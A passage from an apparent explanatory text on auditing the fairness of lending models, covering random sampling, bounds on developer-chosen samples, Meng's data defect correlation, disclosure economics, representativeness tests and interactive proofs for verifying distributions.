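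Changing the tests every year makes the results harder to compare. If the lender's ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.82, readers won't know whether the lender became fairer or the auditor's new questions were easier. One solution is to repeat a fixed core of tests every year and add a new random set each time. A large gap between the two results would suggest that the lender had prepared for the core.

Auditors who try to spread their visits evenly can become predictable again. If an auditor visits five of 100 branches each year and never returns to one until it has seen them all, the half already visited after ten years are safe from inspection for now. If the auditor instead draws from all 100 every year, some branches get visits in consecutive years and others wait a long time, but no branch can assume that it is safe.

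### What the auditor can announce

An audit plan doesn't have to be secret. Readers need to know how the auditor worked in order to judge the result, and the lender has a right to know what standard it must meet. Only some details help the lender to cheat:

| Part of the plan | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| Definition of the population and of an error | Before the audit |
| Sample size and each record's chance of selection | Before the audit |
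| Pass mark | Before the audit |
| Selected records | After the lender has fixed the list |
| Branches and dates of visits | On arrival |
| Search terms and test applications | After the audit, if the auditor won't reuse them |

Publishing each record's chance of selection can even help, because the lender can see that cheating isn't worth the risk. But if a rule gives some records no chance, as the dollar threshold used by HealthSouth's auditors did, the auditee can hide problems in those records as soon as it learns the rule. Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, since staff can work it out from the questions auditors asked in earlier years.

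An auditor who draws the sample in private could steer it to favour or punish a client. To prevent this, the auditor can choose a long random number and publish only its cryptographic hash, which commits the auditor to the number without revealing it. Once the lender has fixed its list, it supplies a random number too, and the two numbers together determine the sample. Because the auditor has already committed to its number, it can't steer the result, and the lender can't predict the result without knowing that number. When the visits are over, the auditor reveals its number so that anyone with the list can repeat the draw. If the auditor refuses to reveal it, readers should disregard the audit.

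## What a sample chosen by the developer can prove

Many auditors never get to draw their own sample. The auditor that Lafargue and colleagues describe receives records that the developer chose and calculates the disparate impact ratio from those alone. If this auditor has established how many records exist, the conclusions it can draw from a pass depend on what it is willing to assume about the records it hasn't seen.

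### Assuming nothing about the unseen records

Suppose a lender discloses a share *f* of one group's records, and the approval rate among them is *p*. The disclosed approvals make up *fp* of the whole group. The unseen records make up the remaining 1 − *f*, and they could all be refusals or all be approvals, so:

*fp* ≤ true approval rate ≤ *fp* + 1 − *f*

If the lender discloses 10% of each group's records and half of the disclosed records in each group are approvals, each group's true approval rate lies between 5% and 95%. The auditor calculates a ratio of 1.0 between the groups' approval rates from the disclosed records, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05.

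The range is 1 − *f* wide, so its width depends on the fraction of records the lender discloses, not the number. When the lender chooses the records, 100,000 out of a million leave as much room for doubt as 100 out of 1,000. With a random sample, precision depends mainly on the number of records sampled, and the size of the population hardly matters.

If the lender discloses the same share of both groups, with the same approval rate in each, the ratio is certain to be 0.8 or higher only when *f* is at least 4 / (4 + *p*):

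| Approval rate among disclosed records | Share of records the lender must disclose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 82% |

The required share is highest when approvals are rare, because a few hidden approvals in one group then change the ratio a lot. If the disclosed rates are equal, the true demographic parity gap can be as large as 1 − *f*, so the developer must disclose 90% of the records to show that the gap is at most 10 points.

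Proving that a lender fails is just as hard. Suppose the disclosed approval rates are 60% and 42%, the true rates of the lender with a ratio of 0.70. The auditor would still have to see more than 94% of each group's records to be certain that the ratio is below 0.8.

The same calculation applies to the lender whose export tool left out incomplete files. Its 1,200 complete files gave a ratio of 0.89. An auditor who knew that another 800 files existed, and how many came from each group, could conclude only that the ratio for all 2,000 files was at least 0.38.

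Sometimes a single outside figure can prove more than the sample. If the lender's bank confirms that it paid out 1,900 loans on 2,000 applications, at most 100 applicants were refused. Even if all 100 were among the 1,000 applicants in group B, the ratio would be 0.90, so the lender passes without submitting any records. But if the bank reports 1,020 loans, the total doesn't show whether the lender passes, even combined with a sample. A lender that disclosed 100 records from each group, with 60 approvals in each, could still have approved 960 people in group A and only those 60 in group B.

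Selection is usually less extreme than this, but the auditor still needs to say how extreme it could have been. If the lender discloses 10% of its records and both groups have a 50% approval rate in that sample, a pass at 0.8 holds for the full records as long as each group's hidden approval rate is within about 6 percentage points of its disclosed rate. An auditor who passes the lender on this sample is assuming something like this, and should state the assumption and ask for evidence. In the export-tool example, approval rates in the complete and incomplete files differed by 17 points in group A and 32 in group B, although nobody had meant to select anything.

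### How far a slight tilt can mislead

Between the worst case and a random draw lies the more common situation, where the sample leans somewhat towards one outcome. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The first term, *ρ*, is the correlation across the population between a record's outcome and whether the record is in the sample. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is positive if approvals are more likely than refusals to be sampled. The second term shrinks as the sample covers more of the population and reaches zero when it covers everything. The third, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the outcomes. For approvals and refusals, it is largest, at 0.5, when half the applicants are approved.

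The formula follows from algebra alone. Each record has an *R* of 1 if it is in the sample and 0 if not, and a *G* of 1 if it is an approval and 0 if it is a refusal. The sample's approval rate is the population average of *R* × *G*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true rate leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), which gives the formula. It holds for any method of selection, provided the recorded outcomes are correct.

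Suppose a developer submits 1,000 of 10,000 records, the true approval rate is 50%, and the correlation between approval and selection is 0.05. The error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the sample shows an approval rate of 57.5%. To produce this error, the developer needs only a slight imbalance in selection, submitting 11.5% of the approvals and 8.5% of the refusals.

Meng also calculates how large a random sample would have to be to have the same typical error. This effective sample size is approximately:

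*f* / (1 − *f*) ÷ *ρ*²

Here it is 0.111 / 0.0025, or about 44. For the information it gives about the approval rate, the auditor could swap the 1,000 chosen records for 44 random ones. With other correlations, the same 1,000 records would be worth:

| Correlation | Approvals disclosed | Refusals disclosed | Error, in percentage points | Equivalent random records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.3% | 9.7% | 1.5 | 1,000 |
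| 0.05 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 7.5 | 44 |
| 0.10 | 13% | 7% | 15 | 11 |
| 0.20 | 16% | 4% | 30 | 3 |

The correlation in the first row is about what chance produces in a random sample from 10,000 records. Random selection leaves a small correlation, close to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the size of the population. Chance correlations therefore shrink as the population grows, but a correlation caused by bias in the developer's selection may not.

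If the developer had 10 million records and submitted a million of them with the same tilt, the sample would still be off by 7.5 points and would be about as accurate as 44 random records. But the usual formula for a random sample would give a margin of error of 0.1 points, against 3 points for the sample of 1,000. Both margins are far smaller than the actual error, and the larger sample looks more convincing even though it is no more accurate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

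Statisticians can measure the correlation in election polls because the true result is later known. In a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeats the analysis for 2024. The poll's error was within the usual margin in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but its error on Trump's vote exceeded ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

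Readers should be careful if a developer quotes its own "effective sample size". The term usually refers to an older measure that corrects for giving some records more weight than others. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this measure does not account for any remaining selection bias.

In a fairness audit, the difference between the groups' errors matters most. If a sample overstates both groups' approval rates by 7.5 points, the gap between them stays the same, and the lender's ratio of group B's rate to group A's rises only from 0.70 to 0.73. Overstating just one group's rate changes the ratio more. Suppose group B has 10,000 applicants and a true approval rate of 42%, and the lender discloses 10% of the records. A correlation of 0.04 between approval and disclosure is enough to raise group B's apparent rate to 48%. If the sample shows group A's rate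 accurately, at 60%, the ratio reaches 0.80.

### Why the sample cannot reveal its own error

An auditor who knew the correlation could correct the approval rate. But *R* is 1 for every record in the sample, and a correlation can't be calculated when one of the variables never varies. To estimate it, the auditor has to compare disclosed records with undisclosed ones. Meng also argues that if the sample did reveal the correlation, the formula would give the exact error, and anyone could turn a biased sample into a perfect one without knowing how it was chosen.

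For the same reason, examining the 1,000 records more closely doesn't help. The 575 approvals could come from a random sample of a population with a 57.5% approval rate or a biased sample of a population with a 50% rate. To tell which, the auditor needs information from outside the sample.

The sampling rate and the approval rate limit the correlation. In the worst case from the start of this section, the lender discloses every approval it gave, and the sample shows an approval rate of 50% when the true rate is 5%. The correlation is then about 0.69. The worst-case bounds and Meng's formula therefore agree, and an auditor who says the worst case is unrealistic is claiming that the correlation is well below 0.69.

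How far below is a matter of judgement. For elections, Meng suggests using the correlations from past votes as a guide to the next one, since they reflect how people respond to surveys. A regulator with access to full records could similarly measure how far earlier submissions differed from those records. This would work reasonably well for accidental selection, since an export tool that drops incomplete files will probably go on dropping them. It works badly against a developer that selects on purpose, because the developer can change its selection once auditors rely on the old figure. The very small correlations in election surveys are also a poor guide to deliberate selection, because survey respondents choose only whether they themselves take part, while a developer can see every outcome before choosing the sample.

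Mehrhoff (2017), of the German central bank, calculates what share of a population a biased sample must cover to beat 400 random records. The sample must cover 50% of the population if the correlation is 0.05, 80% if it is 0.1, and over 99% if it is 0.5. A sample that covers most of the population can therefore be good evidence if the selection was nearly neutral. If the selection was far from neutral, 400 random records are better than almost any sample short of the full log.

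*Big data, big problems* (2021), part of a dispute over surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, criticizes Meng's approach for leaving out every source of error except selection and for not helping to judge whether a survey is good for tracking trends. Both criticisms apply to audits. A false approval in the log doesn't show up in the correlation. And if the lender's selection is tilted by the same amount every year, its reported approval rate can be wrong every year while the change from one year to the next is about right. But to rely on that change, the auditor has to know that the tilt stayed the same, which it can't learn from the samples.

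### Treating silence as bad news

Statisticians ask how the records were chosen, and economists also ask why the developer didn't send the others. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that buyers can often work out what a seller is hiding. Milgrom (1981) writes in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

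Suppose four lenders have ratios of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Each can publish its true ratio or say nothing, and readers know the four figures but not which lender has which. If all four stay silent, readers expect each to have the average, 0.80, so the two best lenders gain by publishing. Once they have, readers expect 0.70 from a silent lender, so the one with 0.75 publishes too. Readers then know that the only lender still silent has a ratio of 0.65. Economists call this unravelling.

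The argument also applies to a single lender's records. If the lender submits 200 records and withholds 1,800, a fully sceptical reader assumes that the hidden records from group A are all approvals and those from group B all refusals, which again gives the worst-case bound. Any lender whose true ratio is better than this bound gains by disclosing more, so in theory the reader's scepticism can lead it to disclose every record, even if no law requires it to.

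This argument often fails in practice because it depends on several conditions. Readers must be able to verify what the lender publishes, and publishing must do the lender little harm. Suppose publishing hurts each of the four lenders as much as losing 0.06 from its ratio. The two best still publish, but the lender with 0.75 would be left with the equivalent of 0.69, which is worse than the 0.70 that readers would expect of a silent lender. It therefore stays silent, as does the lender with 0.65, and readers can't tell them apart. Breaking privacy rules and revealing trade secrets are harms of this kind. Honest developers may withhold records to avoid them, and dishonest ones can use them as an excuse.

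Readers must also know that the developer has something to disclose. *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) models a sender that sometimes has no evidence. A sender with bad news can then stay silent and look like one with nothing to report. Over time, the sender may even benefit from withholding some good news, so that readers get used to silence and stop inferring anything from it. A lender that never recorded its applicants' ethnicity has no ratio to publish, and one that calculated a bad ratio can pretend to be in the same position. A rule requiring lenders to keep these records would remove that excuse. So would a count of the population, since the lender can't deny having 1,800 more files when the auditor knows they exist.

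Finally, a developer may have an innocent reason for withholding records. *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research that found top business schools the least likely to disclose their rankings, and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Similarly, the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them, while fairly good ones did, to stand out from worse ones. A well-known developer might also feel it has nothing to prove. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat missing records as proof of unfairness, but it can still refuse to pass a system without seeing them.

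Auditors can make this easier by announcing the refusal in advance as a rule, much as US government auditors count a single item they can't test as an error. They should also be careful about asking for a fixed number of records, the case that *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies. If an auditor asks for exactly 200 records, the lender has no chance to volunteer the rest, so the auditor learns nothing from their absence. It would be better to ask for at least 200 and to say how the auditor will treat any records the lender withholds.

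### When expected selection helps the evaluator

The main result of Di Tillio and colleagues is that an evaluator who knows it is seeing the best results can sometimes decide better than one who sees the same number of random results.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests of a system and reports only the highest score. Each score is the system's true quality plus some luck, and the auditor knows that there were ten tests. It can then subtract the average luck of a best-of-ten result. What matters is how much the luck still varies after this correction. If the luck in a single test has a standard deviation of 1 point, the results for three common distributions are:

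| Distribution of luck | Remaining error, one random score | Remaining error, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.59 |
| Gumbel | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 1 | 1.24 |

If luck is normally distributed, extremely lucky scores are so rare that the best of ten is usually about 1.5 points above the true quality. The auditor can subtract 1.5 and get a better estimate than one random score would give. The exponential distribution has a longer upper tail, so the best score may be slightly lucky or extremely lucky, and the auditor can't tell which. The estimate is then worse than one from a random score. With a Gumbel distribution, selection shifts the whole distribution of scores up by a fixed amount, so once the auditor subtracts that amount, the estimate is exactly as good as one from a random score.

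Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the luck is no more than *x*. When the developer reports a single score, selecting it from more tests always helps if log(−log *F*(*x*)) is concave, as it is for normally distributed luck, and always harms if it is convex. A similar condition on the ratio of the probability density to *F* applies when the developer reports several scores. Teachers use this kind of selection when they let students answer their best two questions out of three.

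This helps little in most fairness audits, because it requires the auditor to know how many results the developer chose from. Di Tillio and colleagues show that with Gumbel luck, any uncertainty about this number leaves the evaluator worse off than random results would. With normal luck, the evaluator can still be better off if the uncertainty is small. An evaluator who doesn't suspect that the results were selected will accept almost any system if the developer has enough hidden results to choose from.

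The theorem also assumes scores that vary smoothly, while loan decisions are either approvals or refusals. If a lender picks the 100 most favourable of group B's 1,000 records, it sends 100 approvals whether it approved 150, 420 or 900 people. The auditor learns that the lender approved at least 100 people in group B, and no correction can extract more from the sample.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2017), comes closer to this case. A researcher wants approval for a treatment that may or may not work in each of two cities, with even odds in both. Patients' health varies too, so a middling result may mean that the treatment worked or that the patient was healthy anyway. The researcher privately learns whether the treatment works in one city, and holds the trial there if it does and in the other city if it doesn't. The evaluator can't see this choice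 but expects it, and cares about the average effect across both cities:

| Result of the trial | Expected average effect, random city | Expected average effect, chosen city |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Worst | 0.25 | 0 |

A good result is weaker evidence when the researcher chose the city, because the evaluator would have expected a good result anyway. A bad result is stronger evidence, because a treatment that failed even where the researcher wanted to test it works in neither city. The researcher's choice of city therefore helps an evaluator who would approve unless the evidence is very bad. It harms one who demands convincing evidence before approving, such as a fairness auditor who presumes that a system is unfair until the records show otherwise.

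If the evaluator requires an expected effect of 0.70, choosing the city harms the researcher as well, because no result from a chosen city can meet that requirement, although the best result from a random city would have. The researcher would do better to let someone else pick. Similarly, a developer with a fair system has good reason to ask for a random sample, since a sceptical auditor will discount anything the developer chose.

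Real evaluators may not be so sceptical. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested this kind of model with people playing the two roles. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The chance to manipulate the sample always benefited the researchers, though in theory it should sometimes have hurt them, probably because the evaluators didn't discount the chosen evidence enough. An auditor that relies on its own scepticism would be wise to write down how much it will discount the evidence before it sees the results.

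### What chosen records do establish

A chosen record can prove that something happened. If one genuine file shows that the lender refused an applicant because of ethnicity, the claim that this never happens is false, whoever picked the file. Pairs of records can also prove what caused a difference in decisions. Suppose two applications match in every input except the applicant's group, and the model approved one and refused the other. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the difference in group caused the different decisions.

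A sample chosen by the lender can also establish a minimum number of unjustified refusals. If an auditor finds 12 in 200 files that the lender selected, there were at least 12 among the 2,000 decisions. If the sample were random, the auditor could estimate a total of about 120, but the lender's selection rules out that estimate. The total could be far more than 120 if the lender sent its best files, or only 12 if it sent its most doubtful cases to get advice. The auditor can report the 12 as a fact and ask how the lender picked the files.

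An upper limit takes much more checking to prove. Suppose the auditor wants to show that fewer than 5% of the 2,000 decisions are wrong. If the lender chooses the records, the auditor has to check 1,901 and find no errors, because the other 99 could all be wrong. A random sample of 58 records with no errors is enough for 95% confidence. Checking 1,901 gives certainty, but few auditors would think that worth reading another 1,843 records.

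Still, records chosen by the developer can save an auditor work if the auditor can sample the rest at random. Suppose the developer has disclosed 5,000 of 10,000 records, chosen however it liked. The auditor counts the approvals in that half exactly, so only the other half is uncertain. If the auditor draws 200 records at random from the undisclosed half and about half are approvals, the approval rate there has a margin of error of about 7 points. Because the undisclosed records are half of the total, the margin for the whole population is about 3.5 points. A random sample from all 10,000 would need about 800 records for the same margin. The developer's choice of the first 5,000 doesn't bias the result, because the auditor doesn't use them to estimate the approval rate among the rest.

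## Testing a submitted sample for signs of selection

An auditor who can't draw from the undisclosed records can still check whether the submitted ones look like a random draw. A representativeness test measures how far the sample differs from other information about the population and compares that difference with what chance alone would produce. The auditor needs this other information because they can't tell from the sample alone how the developer chose it.

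### What the tester can compare

A loan record contains the applicant's features (such as income and age), the applicant's group and the lender's decision. How much of this a tester can check depends on the comparison data:

| Comparison data | What the tester can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public statistics | Features and groups, usually one at a time | May describe a different population |
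| Independent sample of applicants | Features and groups together | Usually lacks the decisions |
| Full records | Features, groups and decisions | Records may be missing |

Public statistics are cheap to obtain, but comparing a submitted sample with them can easily mislead. If 20% of a city's adults are over 65 but only 5% of the submitted applicants are, the lender may have left older applicants out of the sample, or older people may apply for fewer loans.

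An independent sample of applicants avoids this problem. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) gave their detector such a sample, with features and groups but no decisions. They found that a subset chosen to look fair can be very hard to distinguish from a random draw.

A tester who doesn't have the decisions is at a serious disadvantage. Suppose the 100 applicants submitted from group B have the same mix of ages and incomes as all 1,000 in the group. A tester who can compare only ages and incomes will find nothing wrong, even if 60 of the 100 were approved when a random draw would have included about 42 approvals. The tester could ask the people in the independent sample for their decision letters.

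Selection is also harder to detect when there are many features to compare. In preliminary experiments, Fukuchi and colleagues found that tests on several features at once had very little power to detect it. They therefore specified for their detector which single feature the lender used in its decisions, information that a real tester would seldom have.

A tester with the full records can compare everything, including the decisions. The supervisory authority described by Lafargue and colleagues is in this position.

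### Four measures of difference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves. For incomes, each curve gives the share of applicants who earn no more than a given amount. If 40% of all applicants earn $30,000 or less but only 28% of those in the submitted sample do, the gap at $30,000 is 12 percentage points. For a yes-or-no decision, the statistic is the difference between the two approval rates.

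The Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far apart the values are. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, with each move counted as the share moved times the distance. Suppose a sample matches the full records except that 5% of its applicants earn $130,000 instead of $30,000. The KS statistic is 5 points, and it would still be 5 points if the higher income were $31,000. The Wasserstein distance is $5,000 (5% of $100,000) in the first case and $50 (5% of $1,000) in the second. With several features, the tester has to decide how many dollars of income count the same as a year of age, and the result depends on that choice.

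The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how common each kind of record is. If a kind makes up a share *p* of the sample and *q* of the full records, the divergence is the sum over all kinds of:

*p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

It is zero if the shares all match. For example, the lender with a ratio of 0.70 might submit 100 records from each group, with 60 approvals in each:

| Kind of record | Share of full records | Share of sample | *p* × ln(*p* / *q*) |
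|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Group A, refused | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Group B, approved | 21% | 30% | 0.107 |
| Group B, refused | 29% | 20% | −0.074 |

The divergence is about 0.033. If the sample contained a kind of record that the full records lack, *q* would be zero and the divergence would be infinite. This makes the measure particularly good at detecting altered records.

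Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity score for pairs of records, for example 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. The tester averages the score over pairs within the sample, pairs within the full records, and mixed pairs with one record from each. The squared MMD is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third. If the sample has the same mix as the full records, the three averages are about equal and the squared MMD is close to 0. Otherwise the mixed pairs are less alike and the squared MMD is larger.

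### Setting the threshold with repeated random draws

To judge whether a divergence of 0.033 is large, the tester needs to know how much divergence chance alone produces. A tester with the full records can draw many random samples of the same size as the submitted one, measure each sample's divergence from the full records, and find the value that only 5% of them exceed. If the submitted sample's divergence is above that value, the tester rejects the sample.

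For the lender, about 95% of random samples with 100 people from each group have a divergence below 0.013. Fewer than one in 1,000 would reach 0.033, so the tester would reject this sample.

Lafargue and colleagues set their thresholds this way for all their measures except KS, so those thresholds adjust to the sample size. The draws should also follow the procedure agreed with the lender. If the contract asks for equal numbers from each group, a tester who drew from the whole list would reject honestly drawn samples whenever one group was smaller.

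A test with a 5% threshold fails one honest sample in 20. If the tester runs seven tests and rejects any sample that fails at least one, more honest samples will be rejected. The rate would be 30% if the tests were independent (1 − 0.95^7), but it is lower because they overlap. To bring it back to 5%, the tester can run all seven tests on every random draw and loosen the thresholds until only 5% of the draws fail at least one. More of the selected samples will then pass too.

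### What escaped detection in seven datasets

Lafargue and colleagues measured how much a sample could improve a model's apparent ratio without failing a test. They used seven datasets, each with a model whose disparate impact ratio was below 0.8. The tester had the full records and ran seven tests at the 5% level. It applied the KL, Wasserstein and MMD measures to groups and decisions alone and again with all the features included, and the KS test to the decisions. These were the highest ratios that escaped every test:

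| Dataset | Ratio in full records | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

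The tests worked fairly well for four of the seven datasets, where no undetected sample came near the common threshold of 0.8. For the other three, an undetected sample could reach that threshold even when it contained a fifth of all the records. These figures are the best results from many attempts, so a typical selected sample would do worse, but a better method might exceed them.

The income and travel-time models started close to 0.8, so a small change was enough to reach it. The bank fraud model started much lower, but the outcome being compared occurs in only about 1% of its records, so a few records can change the ratio a lot. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people in one group get a favourable outcome, and four of 1,000 in the other. The ratio is 0.40, and six more favourable outcomes in the second group would raise it to 1. Those six people are 0.3% of the 2,000 records, too few to shift most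 measures of overall difference. When outcomes are rare, the auditor should therefore set a minimum number of favourable outcomes from each group, as well as a minimum number of records.

Photographs were harder to check. Lafargue and colleagues also tested models that classify pictures of celebrities, with ratios of about 0.35. Comparing pixels is a poor way to compare what pictures show, so they compared numerical summaries produced by image-recognition networks. With 10% samples, a sample with a ratio of at least 0.8 went undetected in 17 of the 18 set-ups. With 20% samples, no undetected sample reached 0.7. They recommend testing both the raw images and the summaries.

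### Why larger samples and combined tests help

Chance differences between a sample and the population shrink as the sample grows, so the tester can set a tighter threshold. Suppose a large lender has true approval rates of 60% and 42%, and submits a sample that shows 56% and 45%. The ratio in the sample is 0.80, just enough to pass. The standard error is the typical chance variation in a sample's rate, and a tester using the 5% level rejects a difference of about two standard errors or more:

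| Difference from the true figures | 250 people per group | 2,500 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's rate, 4 points lower | 1.3 standard errors | 4.1 standard errors |
| Group B's rate, 3 points higher | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap between groups, 7 points smaller | 1.6 | 5.0 |

With 250 people per group, none of the three differences looks suspicious, but with 2,500 all of them are too large to attribute to chance. The gap provides the strongest evidence because it combines both shifts. A tester who checked it would need only about 380 people per group to reject this sample.

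A lender just below the threshold is much harder to catch. If the true rates were 60% and 46.8%, a ratio of 0.78, a sample showing 59.3% and 47.5% would pass the audit. Detecting that shift would take about 9,600 people per group. As with the tolerable rate, the auditor should base the sample size on the smallest distortion that would change the verdict.

A tester can't detect selection in some small samples, because the lender with a true ratio of 0.70 passes the fairness audit by chance in about 16% of random samples with 100 people per group. The tester can't reject all samples like these without rejecting many honest ones. Passing the selection test is therefore weak evidence in the developer's favour unless the sample is large.

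Combining tests helps because each measure misses some differences that another detects. In the experiments, the KL tests rejected every sample with altered records for the employment, public coverage and bank fraud datasets, although some of those samples had small Wasserstein distances from the full records. But adding more tests doesn't always help. When Lafargue and colleagues left out the two MMD tests, the results hardly changed, except that the highest undetected ratio for bank fraud in 20% samples rose from 0.80 to 0.85. They mainly recommend requiring larger samples.

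### When the developer knows the tests

The highest undetected ratios depend on the auditee knowing which tests the authority will run. Lafargue and colleagues call this a reasonable legal assumption. A company facing a penalty can expect to learn how the authority judged it, and other companies can read about the method once the authority has explained it in one case.

However, the authority doesn't have to reveal its tests before the developer submits its sample. An honest developer needs to know how to draw the sample, but not what the authority will compare. The authority could write down its tests and thresholds, publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, and release the document once it has the sample. This would also protect the developer, because the authority couldn't try dozens of comparisons and report only the one the sample failed.

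The authority could also vary the features it compares from one audit to the next, though this works less well over time if it always picks from the same short list. It should accept only one submission per audit, because a developer that can keep replacing rejected samples will eventually submit one that passes.

### What a failed test proves

An authority with the full records can calculate the ratio itself or draw its own random sample, so it needs a representativeness test mainly to establish misconduct.

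A failed test is evidence that the sample wasn't drawn at random, but it doesn't show why. For example, the lender whose export tool accidentally dropped incomplete files would fail any sensible test, because group B's approval rate in the remaining files was about ten standard errors too high.

Investigators can learn more from how the missing records differ from the submitted ones. If every missing file lacks an income document, and the export tool had the same setting long before the audit, the lender's explanation is credible. If the sample matches the full records on age, income and district but has far too many approvals in group B, an innocent explanation is much harder to find.

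The authority also needs stronger evidence to accuse a lender than to investigate one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lenders select their samples and the test catches half of them. At the 5% level, about 48 of the 950 honest lenders would also fail, so roughly two-thirds of the lenders that fail would be honest. At the 0.1% level, about one honest lender would fail. The sample with 2,500 people per group in the power example would fail even at that level, but the test would miss smaller distortions. The authority could use the 5% level to decide when to ask questions and the 0.1% level when it considers a penalty.

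### Stretching a few independent draws

Sometimes nobody outside the company has the full records, but the auditor has a few independent draws, for example applicants it found through a credit bureau and whose decision letters it has seen. Since 2018, researchers have studied methods, called interactive proofs for distributions, that could let an auditor in this position use the help of a developer it doesn't trust. The developer is the prover, who knows the whole population and may lie, and the auditor is the verifier, who has only a few draws.

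Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, give a protocol that works for almost any property a computer could check from a full description of the population. It has three main parts:

1. The developer commits to a description of how common each kind of record is, using cryptographic fingerprints.
2. The auditor asks questions about the description, such as how common a particular kind of record is. The commitment forces the developer to answer every question from the same description.
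3. The auditor compares the description with its own draws and rejects it if the two are too far apart. Otherwise it can use the description to check the developer's claim.

If there are *N* possible kinds of record, an auditor working alone needs nearly *N* draws to check many such claims. With the developer's help, the auditor needs about √*N*. For 10,000 kinds, that is roughly 100 draws instead of 10,000, before multiplying by factors that grow quickly with the precision the auditor wants. The auditor still needs some draws because, as Herman and Rothblum point out, verification is impossible without access to the population.

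An auditor needs about √*N* draws even to verify that every kind of record is equally common, however much the prover tells it. But Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) show in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that the number of draws needed to verify that the kinds are far from equally common doesn't depend on *N*.

A guessing game shows how this is possible. The auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to show the prover a real record or one it has invented by picking a kind at random, with every kind equally likely. The prover then guesses whether the record is real. If some kinds are much more common than others among real records, a prover who knows which ones will be right well over half the time, but if all kinds are about equally common, no prover can do much better than chance. A developer that wants to show that its sample is representative, however, has to prove a match,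 which takes more work than proving a mismatch.

An auditor needs far fewer draws if it can restrict which kinds of record they come from. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that can name two kinds of record and receive a random draw from only those two. These draws show how common one kind is relative to the other. With a prover's help, this reduces the draws needed for a large class of properties from about √*N* to a power of log *N*. In an audit, someone other than the developer would have to supply these draws, since a developer that ran the database could choose what to return.

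According to Canonne and colleagues, earlier protocols of this kind also let the verifier learn the whole frequency profile of the developer's data, meaning how many kinds of record occur at each frequency. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) begins the study of versions with formal privacy protection.

### Using the developer's help to save reading

For a fairness ratio, *N* has little effect on the number of draws an auditor needs, because two groups and two decisions make only four kinds of record. The number depends mainly on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, prove that verifying a rate to within a margin *g* generally takes about 1/*g*² fresh draws from a real population, even with a prover's help. If the draws come with the lender's decisions,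 the auditor can count the approvals itself and gains almost nothing from the lender's help.

The lender's help is valuable when someone has to read each file, because the auditor then needs to read only about 1/*g* files itself. Suppose the lender claims that 10% of its refusals were unjustified. The auditor draws 1,600 refusals at random and asks the lender to judge each one. If 15% of them were actually unjustified, the lender can support its claim only by misjudging at least 80 files, or 5% of the total. Once the lender has answered, the auditor picks 59 of the files at random and reads them. By the zero-error rule, the chance that it misses every false judgement is below 5%. The auditor still has to obtain all 1,600 files, but it doesn't have to read the other 1,541.

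Honest readers also disagree about some files. Couteau and colleagues allow for this, but the margin *g* must be more than twice the average disagreement. If the lender and the auditor would disagree on 3% of files, the margin must be more than six points, so they can't settle a difference of five points this way.

With computer-generated applicants, the auditor also needs only about 1/*g* draws. A lottery result or another public random number, published after the developer has fixed the model, can determine which applicants the generator produces. The developer evaluates them once, and any number of auditors can check its work with little effort.

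The result then applies only to the generated applicants. If their mix differs from the real one by 1%, a rate for all applicants can be wrong by at most one point. But for a group that makes up a tenth of the generated applicants, Couteau and colleagues put the limit at about 22 points, which is more than the lender's gap of 18.

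## Checking that the model's answers are genuine

When the auditor chooses the test cases, the developer can't submit a curated sample. But the developer usually still runs the model, and can change some of the answers before sending them to the auditor.

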